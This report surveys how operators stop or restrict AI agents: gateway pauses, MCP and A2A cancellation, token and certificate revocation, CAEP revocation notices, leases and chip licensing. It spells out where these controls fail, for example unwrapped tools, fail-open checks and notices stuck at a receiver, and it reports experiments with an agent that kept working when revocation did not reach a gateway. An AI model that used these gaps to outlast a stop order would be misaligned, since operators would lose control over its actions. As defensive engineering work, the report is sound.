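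For SoundGate's decisions to survive a crash, it must write them to disk before answering, which raises the median delay to 7–11 milliseconds. In this mode it handles about 12,000 requests per second from 128 simultaneous clients, but only 124 per second from a single client, which is still more than enough for an agent that takes seconds to choose each action.

The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python. Finding every tool that needs one takes more work, but it is necessary because SoundGate's guarantee holds only if every call to those tools goes through a wrapper (complete mediation). If a developer forgets to wrap the email tool, emails still go out during a pause, and SoundGate's records don't show that this happened.

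Khan therefore tested ways to make the operating system block the unwrapped paths. On Linux, an operator can confine a tool's process so that it can reach no network address except the gate. A tool that someone forgot to wrap then fails with an error on first use, which is inconvenient but safe. Changes to shared files or memory don't cross the network, so they need further restrictions. A tool confined this way presumably can't send an approved email itself, so a real deployment would need another component to carry out the actions the gate releases.

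### Cancelling work on someone else's server

Operators have less control when an agent's work runs on another company's server. Two standards cover most of this section's cases: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. Both only provide a way to request cancellation.

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets out the rules in force since July 2026. Over the web, the agent's software cancels a request by closing the connection on which it expects the answer. For a tool on the same machine, it sends a notification with the request's number. The server "should" then stop work on the request and send no answer, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. It may ignore the notification if the request is unknown, already finished or impossible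 to cancel.

The notification can also arrive too late. The server shouldn't answer a cancelled request, and the agent's software should ignore any answer that comes anyway, so the operator hears nothing whether the server stopped in time or placed the order. To find out, the operator has to check elsewhere, such as the supplier's list of orders. Timeouts have the same weakness, because the software sends a cancellation when it stops waiting.

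How the server stops depends on whoever wrote the tool. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* page for its official Ruby software kit, the server never ends a tool's code by force. It sets a marker, and a long-running tool has to check the marker periodically and quit by itself, or it will run to the end.

MCP handles long jobs through Tasks, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project moved from the experimental core into an extension in July. The server immediately returns a task number, and the agent's software periodically checks the job's status. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* draft states, "A server is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the job's status can stay at "working" and later change to "completed".

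The draft also lets the agent's software delete its records of a job as soon as it has sent the cancellation. This is convenient for a user who has lost interest, but it is a bad idea when stopping a misbehaving agent, because the operator needs the task number to find out how the job ended.

A2A works much the same way. Version 1.0 of its specification, fixed since about March 2026, includes a cancel operation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents don't have to reveal their plans or tools to each other, so an agent that delegates a task can't inspect the other agent to check that it has stopped. According to Google Cloud's *Method* reference for the cancel call, the caller can expect no more updates on the task, and only "if supported". The task may still have effects after the updates stop.

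Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes a command that returns the task's resulting state, so a user can see whether the agent had already finished. In the *a2a js* software kit, the cancel function of a sample agent is empty. This is harmless in the sample, which finishes immediately, but a developer who copies it for a longer job will have an agent that accepts cancellation requests without acting on them.

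Cancelling is still worth doing because a well-built server will stop. But an operator who needs certainty must also block the remote work's actions at an enforcement point it can't avoid. Khan suggests placing SoundGate between an agent and its MCP tools, which would stop any further calls from a cancelled run.

### Restricting an agent without stopping it

A gateway can also take away some of an agent's powers and leave the rest. This is useful when an operator suspects a problem but isn't sure, or when stopping the agent would itself be costly. The company with the purchasing agent might use any of these rules:

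| Rule at the gateway | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Refuse all calls that change anything | Compare offers and read past orders |
| Allow only listed suppliers | Order from those suppliers |
| Allow one order per minute, each up to €500 | Spend up to €30,000 an hour |
| Hold each order for approval | Propose orders and wait |

Limits on rate and amount are useful because they work before anyone notices a problem. In the earlier timeline, the gateway stops the wrong orders after 6 minutes and 35 seconds. Under the third rule, the agent can place at most seven orders in that time, worth up to €3,500 in total. Without the rule, the damage depends on how fast the agent works and how much it orders. The table also shows that modest orders add up quickly if nobody is watching, so such a rule needs a total budget.

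Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* recommends lists of permitted actions, caps on frequency and spending, and a dry run that compares what an agent intends to do with what it is allowed to do. The essay criticises a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley for relying on reviews that start when an agent crosses a threshold, such as a number of calls. By then the agent may already have done the damage. A gateway avoids this if it refuses the next call at the threshold, but not if it only alerts a reviewer. The essay argues for its author's own catalogue of controls and offers no tests of it.

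Operators can easily block a tool that is needed to stop agents. PolicyLayer, which sells an MCP gateway, recommends a rule that hides A2A's cancel tool from agents and blocks calls to it, on the grounds that cancelling can't be undone. The rule makes sense for an agent that shouldn't end other agents' work, but it would leave a supervisor agent unable to stop its own delegates.

Hiding a tool is also not enough to block it. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, an agent's software may keep a copy of the tool list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that the operator hides at 10:06 can therefore remain on the agent's list for some time, so the gateway has to refuse calls to it. The same version puts the type of each request in a header, which lets a gateway tell a tool call from a request for the tool list without opening the message. The gateway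 still has to read the order to enforce a €500 limit.

Permission rules don't replace approval gates or fix faulty ones. Khan points out that a ban can stop a fraudulent refund only by stopping all refunds, while a hold lets a person approve the genuine ones. The email that ended the old supplier's contract was permitted, so even a gateway with perfect permission rules would have let it through during the pause. Switching the agent to read-only when the approval request appears doesn't help either, because the email has already gone by then. The officer would have needed a rule, set in advance, that emails to suppliers also require approval, and a gate that held those emails until someone approved them.

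A restriction is easier to reverse than most stops because the agent keeps its credentials, memory and place in the work, and the operator only has to change the rule back. The operator should first check whether the harness queued the refused calls for retry. If it did, lifting the restriction may send a burst of calls that are no longer needed.

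## Revoking tokens and certificates

A restriction at a gateway leaves the agent's credentials valid, so they still work on any route around the gateway. Revoking the credentials also blocks the agent on those routes, if the revocation reaches every service that accepts the credentials.

Many online services issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard that gives software limited access to an account without giving it the account's password. OAuth separates the server that issues tokens (the issuer) from the services that accept them.

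### Access tokens and refresh tokens

An agent's harness often holds two tokens from the same issuer. It sends the access token with every request to a service, and sends the refresh token only to the issuer, to get a new access token. The purchasing agent's harness uses a refresh token to replace its 15-minute access token. If an officer cancels only the access token, the agent may be interrupted for no more than a second or two, because the harness can fetch a replacement straight away.

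*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for cancelling a token. An issuer that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only "should" be able to revoke access tokens. If it can do both, revoking a refresh token should also cancel all access tokens that came from the same grant of permission. The officer should therefore revoke the refresh token, because an issuer that cancels only an access token may leave the refresh token valid.

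The standard is mainly for users who log out or uninstall an app, and two of its rules are awkward in an emergency. The issuer accepts a request only from the software to which it issued the token, so the officer needs either the harness's own login details or a separate administrator's tool. The issuer also sends the same success code whether it has revoked the token or the token was already invalid. This is harmless when a user logs out, because the token is useless either way, but an officer who submits an old token by mistake also gets a success message while the agent keeps using the current one.

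### Checking with the issuer or trusting the token

How quickly a revocation works depends on the kind of access token. A reference token is a string that points to a record at the issuer. The service has to fetch that record whenever someone presents the token, so deleting the record stops the token at the next call. A self-contained token includes the permissions, the expiry time and usually the issuer's signature. The service checks these without contacting the issuer, which saves a lookup, but the token keeps working until it expires, even if the issuer has revoked it.

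Suppose the issuer revokes the purchasing agent's tokens at a random moment in the life of a self-contained 15-minute token. The time left is equally likely to be anything between zero and 15 minutes:

average time left = lifetime / 2 = 7.5 minutes

An agent making two calls a second can make another 900 calls on average after the revocation. If the harness fetched the token just before the revocation, the agent can make 1,800.

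Renewing early raises the average. If a harness fetches a new token every 12 minutes, the newest token always has at least three minutes left, so the average is nine minutes, or 1,080 calls. The worst case stays the same.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardises the lookup. The service sends the token to the issuer and gets back a record whose only compulsory field, "active", is true or false. Services can also do this for self-contained tokens, which makes those tokens as easy to revoke as reference tokens. The issuer should give no reason for a "false", so the reply doesn't show whether an officer revoked the token or it expired.

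Richer allows services to cache the answers, though not beyond the token's expiry, and notes that highly sensitive systems can switch caching off. For an agent that makes two calls a second, the options compare as follows, leaving aside calls already in progress:

| How the service checks | Calls after revocation, on average | At worst | Lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup for every call | 0 | 0 | 2 per second |
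| Lookup, with answers reused for 30 seconds | 30 | 60 | 1 per 30 seconds |
| Self-contained 15-minute token, no lookup | 900 | 1,800 | None |

Alternatively, a service can download a list of token statuses and look up each token in its own copy. The delay before a revocation takes effect then depends mainly on how often the service downloads the list. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, asked for final comments on a format for such lists, the Token Status List, in October 2025, according to the IESG's *Last Call* (2025).

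### Revoking everything an account holds

In an emergency, the officer may not have the agent's tokens or know how many there are. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that contains only the name of an account. The issuer must then revoke all the account's refresh tokens, should cancel its access tokens if it can, and must require a new login before issuing new tokens.

The issuer's success code means only that revocation has begun. An issuer may send this code even if it can't cancel access tokens at all. The issuer may send a separate notice once it has finished, but this is optional. A security tool that reports "revoked" on the first reply may therefore be wrong for the full lifetime of an access token.

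Parecki's draft is about people's accounts and doesn't fit agents well. If an agent works under an employee's account, the order also logs the employee out of every device. Having to log in again is also less of an obstacle for software than for a person, because a harness that has the account's password can do it by itself unless the officer disables the account too. The draft may never become a standard. Its latest version expired at the end of August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF.

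### Certificates and failed checks

A certificate has the same weakness as a self-contained token, and it usually lasts much longer. Suppose the purchasing agent identifies itself to a supplier with a certificate valid for a year. The supplier's server checks the signature and the dates, but both remain correct after the issuer revokes the certificate, so the server has to check for revocation separately.

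A server can check whether an agent's certificate has been revoked by using a certificate revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates that the issuer has revoked. The server downloads the file and refuses the agent if its certificate is on the list. Each list normally includes the time the next one is due, and the server can keep using its copy until then. If the issuer publishes a list once a day, a certificate revoked at a random moment works for another 12 hours on average, enough for 86,400 calls at two a second. The issuer can also list a certificate as on hold and lift the hold later.

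With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the server checks a single certificate and receives a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This works much like token introspection and has the same caching problem, because a response can remain valid for hours or days.

Neither method is reliable if the server fails open, as many programs do, accepting a certificate when it can't get an answer about its status. A network fault or someone deliberately blocking the traffic can then let a revoked certificate pass as valid. The officer gets no warning, because the issuer's records show that the revocation succeeded.

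Failing closed avoids this problem but also turns away legitimate requests. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways and blocked the revocation service from reaching some of them. At a blocking rate of 20%, gateways that refused requests when they couldn't complete a revocation check turned away 20% of legitimate requests.

Servers also tend to check a certificate only when a connection opens. An agent that is already connected can keep sending orders after the revocation, so someone has to close its existing connections too.

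### Pushing notices to services

An issuer can notify services of a revocation instead of waiting for them to ask. Without such notices, an application that uses Keycloak, an open-source login server, usually keeps a user signed in after an administrator revokes the session, until the next token refresh (Darimont, 2026, *Experimental Shared Signals Framework support in Keycloak*).

The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains login standards, approved final specifications to close this gap in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems send each other signed notices about security events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about sessions and credentials. A revocation then takes these steps:

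1. The issuer revokes the agent's session and writes a notice that identifies it.
2. The issuer signs the notice and sends it to a receiver, a system that collects notices for one or more services.
3. The receiver checks the signature, stores the notice and replies that it has accepted it.
4. The receiver passes the revocation on to its gateways, which start refusing the agent's calls.

A receiver can also fetch its notices at intervals, as specified in *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Jones, Scurtescu and colleagues, 2020).

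*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers agents, since its notices can concern "human or robotic users". A notice can include the reason for the revocation and the time it happened. The gap between that time and the time the issuer wrote the notice is part of the propagation delay. Another type of notice can report that an issuer has revoked a certificate, so the server doesn't have to wait for the next revocation list.

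Under the standard by Backman, Jones and colleagues, *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, the reply in step 3 shows only whether the transmission succeeded. According to an IETF draft of that standard, the sender then no longer needs to keep the notice. The reply comes before step 4, so it can't confirm that any gateway has started refusing calls.

Support for these notices is still patchy. Google Workspace (2025) offered a receiver that ends a user's session on request, but only in a closed test. Developers first tested their products together against the final specifications in October 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lists the minimum features that products need to work together, but in September 2026 its working group decided to correct the draft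 and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). An operator therefore can't assume that a supplier's systems will act on a notice.

### Stored but not enforced

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a notice reaches the receiver but gets no further. They label the six stages described earlier C0 to C5:

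| Stage | Evidence | Why the agent may still have access |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer's record of the revocation | The notice isn't in the queue yet |
| C1 | The notice in the sender's queue | It hasn't arrived |
| C2 | The receiver's reply | The receiver may not have stored it |
| C3 | The receiver's stored copy | The gateways may not have it |
| C4 | A receipt from every gateway | A call may get through despite the receipts |
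| C5 | Independent records that show no effects during a set period | Later calls and unlisted gateways aren't covered |

The main experiment ran on 16 rented servers in one region of Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways that stored copies of the agent's permission. Two ran Keycloak, which sent the notices, and its database. Two were receivers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways. Two carried out the effects, one by writing files and the other by adding rows to a database. The last two sent the agent's calls and introduced the fault.

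In each phase, the researchers started a session in Keycloak, ended it and then sent the same 225 calls through the gateways. They had taken the calls from earlier agent runs on MCPMark, a benchmark for work with files and databases, and replaced each action with a harmless one. The only fault was a firewall rule on receiver B that stopped it from sending messages to its four gateways. Receiver B could still accept notices from Keycloak, and the agent's calls could still reach all eight gateways.

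| Phase | Receiver B's status | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Notice accepted and stored | 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | Notice accepted and stored | None | 112 of 225 (49.78%) |
| After removal of the fault | Notice still stored | 4 | 0 of 225 |

The researchers repeated this 30 times, then ran another 30 rounds on 16 new servers, and the counts were the same in every round. The 49.78% follows from the design, because 112 of the 225 calls went to receiver B's gateways. With only two gateways behind receiver B, the share would have been about a quarter. The important result is that all 112 calls took effect after receiver B had accepted and stored the revocation.

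A smaller test with a different policy engine gave the same result, so the problem isn't specific to the gateways that the researchers wrote.

A fixed list of calls can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, so Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, on ten MCPMark tasks. They revoked the agent's session after its first tool call, before it received the result. They ran each task twice with normal delivery and twice with the fault.

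With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused all of them. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, all of which went through, causing 145 effects. The numbers of calls differ so much because the agent soon gave up when gateways refused its calls but kept working when they didn't. Since the number of effects depends on how the agent reacts, 145 is a poor guide to how much damage another agent would do. GPT-4.1 mini was also bad at the tasks, passing the benchmark's check in only 4 of 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. But changes made after an operator orders a stop are just as unwelcome when the agent fails its task.

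### Why delivery receipts can't prove completion

Liu and colleagues also prove that no monitor can reliably confirm a revocation using evidence from C0 to C3 alone. Two revocations can produce exactly the same evidence up to C3 but have different outcomes. In one, every gateway then refuses the agent's calls. In the other, one gateway never gets the notice and lets a call through. The monitor has to give the same verdict in both cases, whether "complete" or "incomplete", so it is wrong in one of them.

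The argument applies to every monitor that lacks evidence from the gateways or the effects. Avoiding its conclusion requires a further assumption, such as that gateways refuse calls by default after a set time without contact. A monitor can then infer from the clock that an isolated gateway has stopped accepting the agent.

Their own monitor starts with a fixed list of gateways and calls and a fixed observation period. It reports a revocation as complete only if every gateway has sent a receipt and the records for all listed calls show no effect by the end of that period. If a call gets through, a late receipt doesn't change the verdict.

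The researchers compared this monitor with simpler rules in eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as completion was wrong in seven cases, and a rule that accepted C4 was wrong in five. The monitor made no mistakes, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the researchers based both the monitor and the cases on the same definition.

A monitor can detect a stuck notice, but another mechanism has to deliver it. In the Keycloak tests, polling worked as a separate delivery method, but it couldn't recover a pushed notice once a receiver had accepted it, because Keycloak no longer treated the notice as pending. A repair therefore has to start when a gateway's receipt is missing, or use another source that gateways can read.

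In the simulation of 1,000 gateways, ordinary pushed notices reached only 80% of gateways at a blocking rate of 20%. Gateways that checked a signed log every ten seconds all received the revocation, but each let through about 51 calls first. When gateways could get missed notices from each other or from a log, they let through fewer than one call each. This method took eight messages per gateway, compared with six for checking the log and 600 for checking every request with the issuer.

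At a blocking rate of 50%, the repair method needed 9.5 messages, over the researchers' limit of 8.1, so they count it as a failure. That seems harsh for such a small overrun, because the method let through only one-thirtieth as many calls as checking the log. But these are simplified models of each method, and real products may perform differently.

Nobody knows how often revocations get stuck this way in practice, and Liu and colleagues make no claim about it. They tested one type of fault on one version of Keycloak, and they wrote the receivers and the software that translates Keycloak's notices into agent permissions themselves. Keycloak's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* documentation describes its sender as experimental and warns against using it in production, although the fault in the experiment occurred after Keycloak had sent its notice.

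Operators can use the result without knowing the failure rate by requiring receipts from gateways before they treat a revocation as complete. Liu and colleagues suggest pausing high-impact calls until those receipts arrive.

### Shared API keys and separate identities

Revoking a credential that several agents share can stop the wrong ones, even if the revocation reaches every gateway. This happens easily with API keys, which are strings that identify a caller to a service and often have no expiry date.

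Suppose the purchasing agent and four others use the same key for a parts catalogue. The provider's log shows one key for all five, so the officer can't use it to tell which agent is sending bad requests. Revoking the key stops all of them. The officer then has to give the four working agents a new key, and if all five read it from the same file, the faulty agent gets it too. An officer who expects these problems may well hesitate, which lengthens the decision part of the stop delay.

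The remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with its own key, tokens and certificate at each service. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends one API key per agent, so that the operator can tell which agent is responsible if a key is running up charges in a loop. To retire an agent, the operator revokes its key on the provider's platform. This is one practitioner's untested advice, but the reasoning is sound. Giving the agent a separate account also solves the problem with Parecki's request, because revoking the agent's tokens no longer logs out an employee.

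Separate identities mean more credentials to manage. A company with 40 agents that each use 12 services needs 480 keys, and someone has to know which key belongs to which agent. Greene has used a credential manager, Infisical, that gives agents access on demand without showing them the credentials. An operator could cut off one agent at the manager, even if a provider allows the company only one key. This is a policy-based stop, and it works only if the agent has no copy of the key.

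Some access also depends on settings outside the agent's account. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight gives the example of an agent that runs under Microsoft's identity service, Entra, and has permissions in Google Cloud. This requires a setting in Google Cloud to trust tokens from Entra. He advises operators to remove that setting when they retire the agent, because otherwise it could give someone more access than the company intended.

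## Permissions that lapse unless renewed

A revocation has to reach every service that accepts the credential, and the agent keeps working wherever the notice doesn't arrive. A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it, so a lost renewal stops the agent. To withdraw the agent's authority, the issuer only has to refuse the next renewal.

### Leases

Leases come from research on file storage. Workstations in the 1980s fetched files from a shared server and kept copies to save time, but a copy went out of date when somebody changed the original. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed giving each workstation "specified rights over property for a limited period of time".

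In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file, during which it can run its own copy without asking the server. Anyone who wants to install a new version has to wait until each leaseholder agrees or its lease runs out. A workstation that has crashed or lost its connection can therefore delay the change for ten seconds at most.

Short leases add little load to a server. Using measurements from V, a research system at Stanford, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease cuts the traffic for checking copies to 10% of the traffic needed to check on every access. The total load on the server was 4.5% higher than with leases that never end. Agents that make frequent calls to a service should benefit in the same way. If an agent makes two calls a second and renews every 20 seconds, one renewal covers 40 calls.

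For files that everyone uses, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server regularly send one renewal to all workstations. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next renewal and waits for the old lease to end, so it doesn't need a record of who holds a copy. This is especially useful to an operator who has lost track of where an agent's credentials are. A server that has lost its records in a crash can likewise wait for the length of the longest lease it ever granted, by which time all the old leases will have expired.

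Gray and Cheriton's workstations check their own leases, which works because they follow the rules. An AI agent may not, so the services have to do the checking. Zhu and Wang accept leases as a way to limit how long an agent's authority outlasts a lost controller, but only if a check covers every use, including uses of credentials derived from the original one. They set the same condition for heartbeat-renewed credentials, which stay valid only while a regular signal keeps arriving.

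"Heartbeat" often refers to a signal that reports an agent's status without renewing its permissions. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), an agent reports to a server at an interval it declares. After 2.5 intervals of silence, or 50 seconds for a 20-second interval, the server marks the agent as unreachable and notifies observers. However, the agent keeps its credentials and may still be placing orders. The signal helps with detection, but it can stop an agent only if someone makes credential renewal depend on it.

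### What a lifetime costs and buys

Three numbers describe a lease: its lifetime L, the interval r at which the agent renews it, and the clock error e, which is the maximum difference between the issuer's clock and the service's clock.

longest time a withdrawn agent can act = L + e

longest outage a healthy agent is sure to survive = L − r

Suppose the purchasing agent's permission lasts 60 seconds, the harness renews it every 20 seconds, and the clocks differ by up to 5 seconds. In the worst case, the harness renews the permission just before the officer gives the command to stop. The agent then has 60 seconds left, plus 5 if the service's clock is slow, so the agent can act for 65 seconds. In the earlier timeline, the last wrong order would go through by 10:07:05 instead of almost 10:21, provided no service reuses an approval after the permission expires.

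For a healthy agent, the worst time for an outage to begin is just before a renewal, when the permission is 20 seconds old and has 40 seconds left. If the issuer recovers within those 40 seconds, the agent renews and continues without interruption. If the service's clock runs 5 seconds ahead, the issuer has only 35 seconds to recover.

The two results are linked because both depend on how long the last permission remains valid. A service can't tell an agent whose issuer is down from one whose issuer has refused to renew, since neither has a newer permission to show. Any remaining time that lets a healthy agent keep working through an outage therefore also lets an agent that was refused renewal keep working.

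| Lifetime | Renewal interval | Withdrawn agent can act for up to | Longest outage a healthy agent is sure to survive | Renewals per second for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 20 s | 65 s | 40 s | 50 |
| 30 s | 20 s | 35 s | 10 s | 50 |
| 30 s | 5 s | 35 s | 25 s | 200 |
| 10 s | 5 s | 15 s | 5 s | 200 |

Cutting the lifetime from 60 to 30 seconds reduces both figures by 30 seconds. Renewing more often restores some of the tolerance for outages but gives the issuer more work, and the guaranteed tolerance always stays below L.

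An operator can give different permissions different lifetimes. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the server can set a different term for each file and each client. The purchasing agent could hold a one-hour permission to read the parts catalogue and a 60-second permission to pay. In an outage, it would soon lose the ability to spend money but could keep comparing offers.

### Workload identities that last an hour

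Many companies already use short-lived credentials for ordinary software. SPIFFE is a set of standards for giving each running program, or workload, an identity that other programs can verify. SPIRE is the software that issues these identities. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, describes how it works:

1. An operator registers the program with a SPIRE server and sets conditions, such as which software image it must run from.
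2. The program requests an identity from a helper on the same machine.
3. The helper finds out from the operating system which program is calling and compares it with the conditions.
4. If they match, the helper creates a key, and the server signs a certificate for it. By default, the certificate lasts one hour.
5. The helper replaces the key and the certificate before they expire.

An operator can withdraw a program's identity by deleting its registration. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the helper normally renews a certificate halfway through its lifetime. With a one-hour certificate, a withdrawn program can therefore keep using its identity for up to an hour, and a healthy one will survive any outage of up to 30 minutes. Operators can also set the length of outage that programs must survive, but SPIRE accepts no value below 24 hours and requires the certificate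 to last at least 12 hours longer than that. A withdrawn program can then keep its authority for the certificate's full lifetime of 36 hours or more.

The formula for outages assumes that the software retries quickly. After a failed contact with the server, SPIRE's helper waits 5 seconds by default, then 1.5 times as long after each further failure, up to 4 minutes. These waits hardly matter for a certificate with half an hour left. For the purchasing agent's 60-second permission, the same pattern would put retries at about 5, 13, 24 and 41 seconds after the first failure. If the issuer recovered after 25 seconds, the next attempt would come about one second after the permission expired, even though the outage was shorter than L − r, which is 40 seconds.

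SPIRE was designed to establish a program's identity, and Vega states that deciding what the program may do is outside its scope. A purchasing agent that orders the wrong parts still runs from the right image on the right machine, so it gets a new certificate every half hour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the strongest pattern as a permanent identity record combined with short-lived, narrow authority. An operator can then let the authority lapse and keep the record for audits.

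Agent protocols don't always require short-lived tokens. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes a case in which the guidelines recommend them but leave enforcement optional.

### The web's move to shorter certificates

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates, has made the best-documented move from revocation towards expiry. On 6 August 2025 it switched off its OCSP service, which checked whether certificates had been revoked. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because every OCSP request revealed to the issuer which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt still publishes revocation lists.

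In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made six-day certificates, which last 160 hours, available to everyone. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) calls revocation unreliable because many programs keep trusting a revoked certificate until it expires, which can take 90 days. Site owners have to request the six-day version, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make it the default.

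Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days by default, but *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* sets out cuts to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028. Industry rules require other public issuers to make similar cuts. By 2028, Let's Encrypt will also reduce how long it can reuse a check that the applicant controls the domain, from 30 days to 7 hours.

That second change matters as much as the first. Suppose somebody proves control of a domain and sells it the same day. Under the 30-day rule, the seller can get a new certificate 30 days later and use it for 90 more, for a total of 120 days. Under the 2028 rules, the total is 45 days and 7 hours. Likewise, if an issuer renews an agent's permissions based on an approval that may be ten minutes old, the agent can act for up to ten minutes longer than L + e after its approval is withdrawn.

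Even six days would be far too long to wait if expiry were the only way to stop an agent. At two calls a second, an agent could make 1,152,000 calls in 160 hours. But experience from the web is useful for judging how often issuers fail.

### When the issuer goes down

On 21 July 2025, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for 7 hours and 47 minutes. Let's Encrypt's *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) traces the outage to an upgrade of the servers that look up internet names. The fault also affected the monitoring tools, so engineers struggled to see whether their repairs were working. A faulty network change caused another complete outage of 45 minutes that December, according to Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025).

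The outages would have affected agents with short-lived permissions, but not most websites, which renew long before the deadline. The table shows what outages of the same length would do to credentials of different lifetimes, assuming renewals are spread evenly and programs retry immediately.

| Credential | Outage it is sure to survive | 45-minute outage | Outage of 7 h 47 min |
|---|---|---|---|
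| 90 days, renewed after 60 | 30 days | All keep working | All keep working |
| 160 hours, renewed after 80 | 80 hours | All keep working | All keep working |
| 1 hour, renewed after 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Half expire | All expire |
| 60 seconds, renewed after 20 | 40 seconds | All expire | All expire |

The one-hour credentials have between 30 and 60 minutes left when the shorter outage begins. Half of them have less than 45 minutes left and expire before it ends.

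An issuer can also stop issuing on purpose. In May 2026, Let's Encrypt found that some of its own certificates lacked a field that industry policy requires, and it disabled issuance until it had changed its configuration (*2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). The website operators who relied on it were not at fault. A company that issues permissions to its own agents needs to plan for such halts, because a security team that finds a flaw in the issuer may have to choose between leaving the issuer running and stopping every agent.

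A second issuer helps only partly. During the July outage, the database company MongoDB used Google Trust Services where it could but was unable to restore backups or create some kinds of new database, according to its *LetsEncrypt API Outage causing Delayed Cluster Modifications* (2025). Google Trust Services itself had to stop issuing certificates on 17 February 2026. With two issuers, the officer must also send an agent's stop order to both, or the agent can renew at the one that did not receive it.

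### Renewal that nobody watches

Certbot, which maintains the certificates of more than 31 million websites, fetches new ones "forever", in the words of Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*. Website owners want this, but an agent that renews automatically keeps its lease until somebody intervenes. Gray and Cheriton noted that an idle client which renews in advance keeps its leases even when it isn't using the files. HashiCorp, which sells software for managing credentials, promotes SPIFFE for groups of AI agents that establish trust "without human intervention".

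With fully automatic renewal, a lease still protects against lost messages, but a forgotten agent can run for years on 60-second permissions. Renewal has to depend on something that ends, such as an open task, a remaining budget or a recent approval by a person.

No person can approve a renewal every 20 seconds, so an operator can use two leases. An employee approves the purchasing agent for an eight-hour shift, and the issuer automatically renews the agent's 60-second permission while that approval is in force. If the officer orders a stop, the agent has at most 65 seconds left. If nobody notices a problem, it still stops soon after the shift ends. However, an employee who approves the agent every morning out of habit, without checking it, is hardly a better safeguard than Certbot's automatic renewal.

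Let's Encrypt advises site owners to set up alerts for certificates that fail to renew on time. Operators of agents also need alerts for permissions that keep renewing after the task is finished or the responsible employee has left.

### Clocks that can't be trusted

The 65-second limit holds only if the clocks are right to within 5 seconds. If somebody sets the service's clock back by an hour, an agent whose permission has been withdrawn keeps it for an extra hour. Gray and Cheriton point out that only some clock errors are dangerous. A leaseholder with a slow clock may use a lease that has ended, but a fast clock only makes it renew too early. With agents, the service checks the lease, so its clock must not run slow and the agent must not be able to change it. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that an agent has stopped only if the time comes from an authenticated source and the operator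 has stated the largest possible clock error.

If the issuer sends a duration instead of an end time, the gateway's clock doesn't have to agree with the issuer's. A gateway that receives "valid for 60 seconds" can count down by itself, so its clock only has to run at roughly the right speed. The operator must still allow for the time the message takes to arrive.

### Chips that need a licence

The proposals mentioned earlier for chips that run only with a valid authorisation rely on the same principle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which the licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. A related proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a secure processor next to the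 chip to check the chip's use against rules that can change.

Counting work avoids the problem of clocks, but it makes it hard to predict how long a chip will keep running after renewals stop. A licence for a week of work at full speed lasts ten weeks on a chip that runs at a tenth of its capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the chip doesn't need an internet connection, because somebody can deliver the licence on a physical storage device.

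These are designs, although some of the parts exist. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argues that existing chips could support a minimal version within a year through an update to their firmware, the basic software built into the chip. The chips would need three fairly common security features: a check that the firmware is genuine, protection against reinstalling an older version, and secure permanent memory. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has said the industry should build real-time kill switches into AI clusters.

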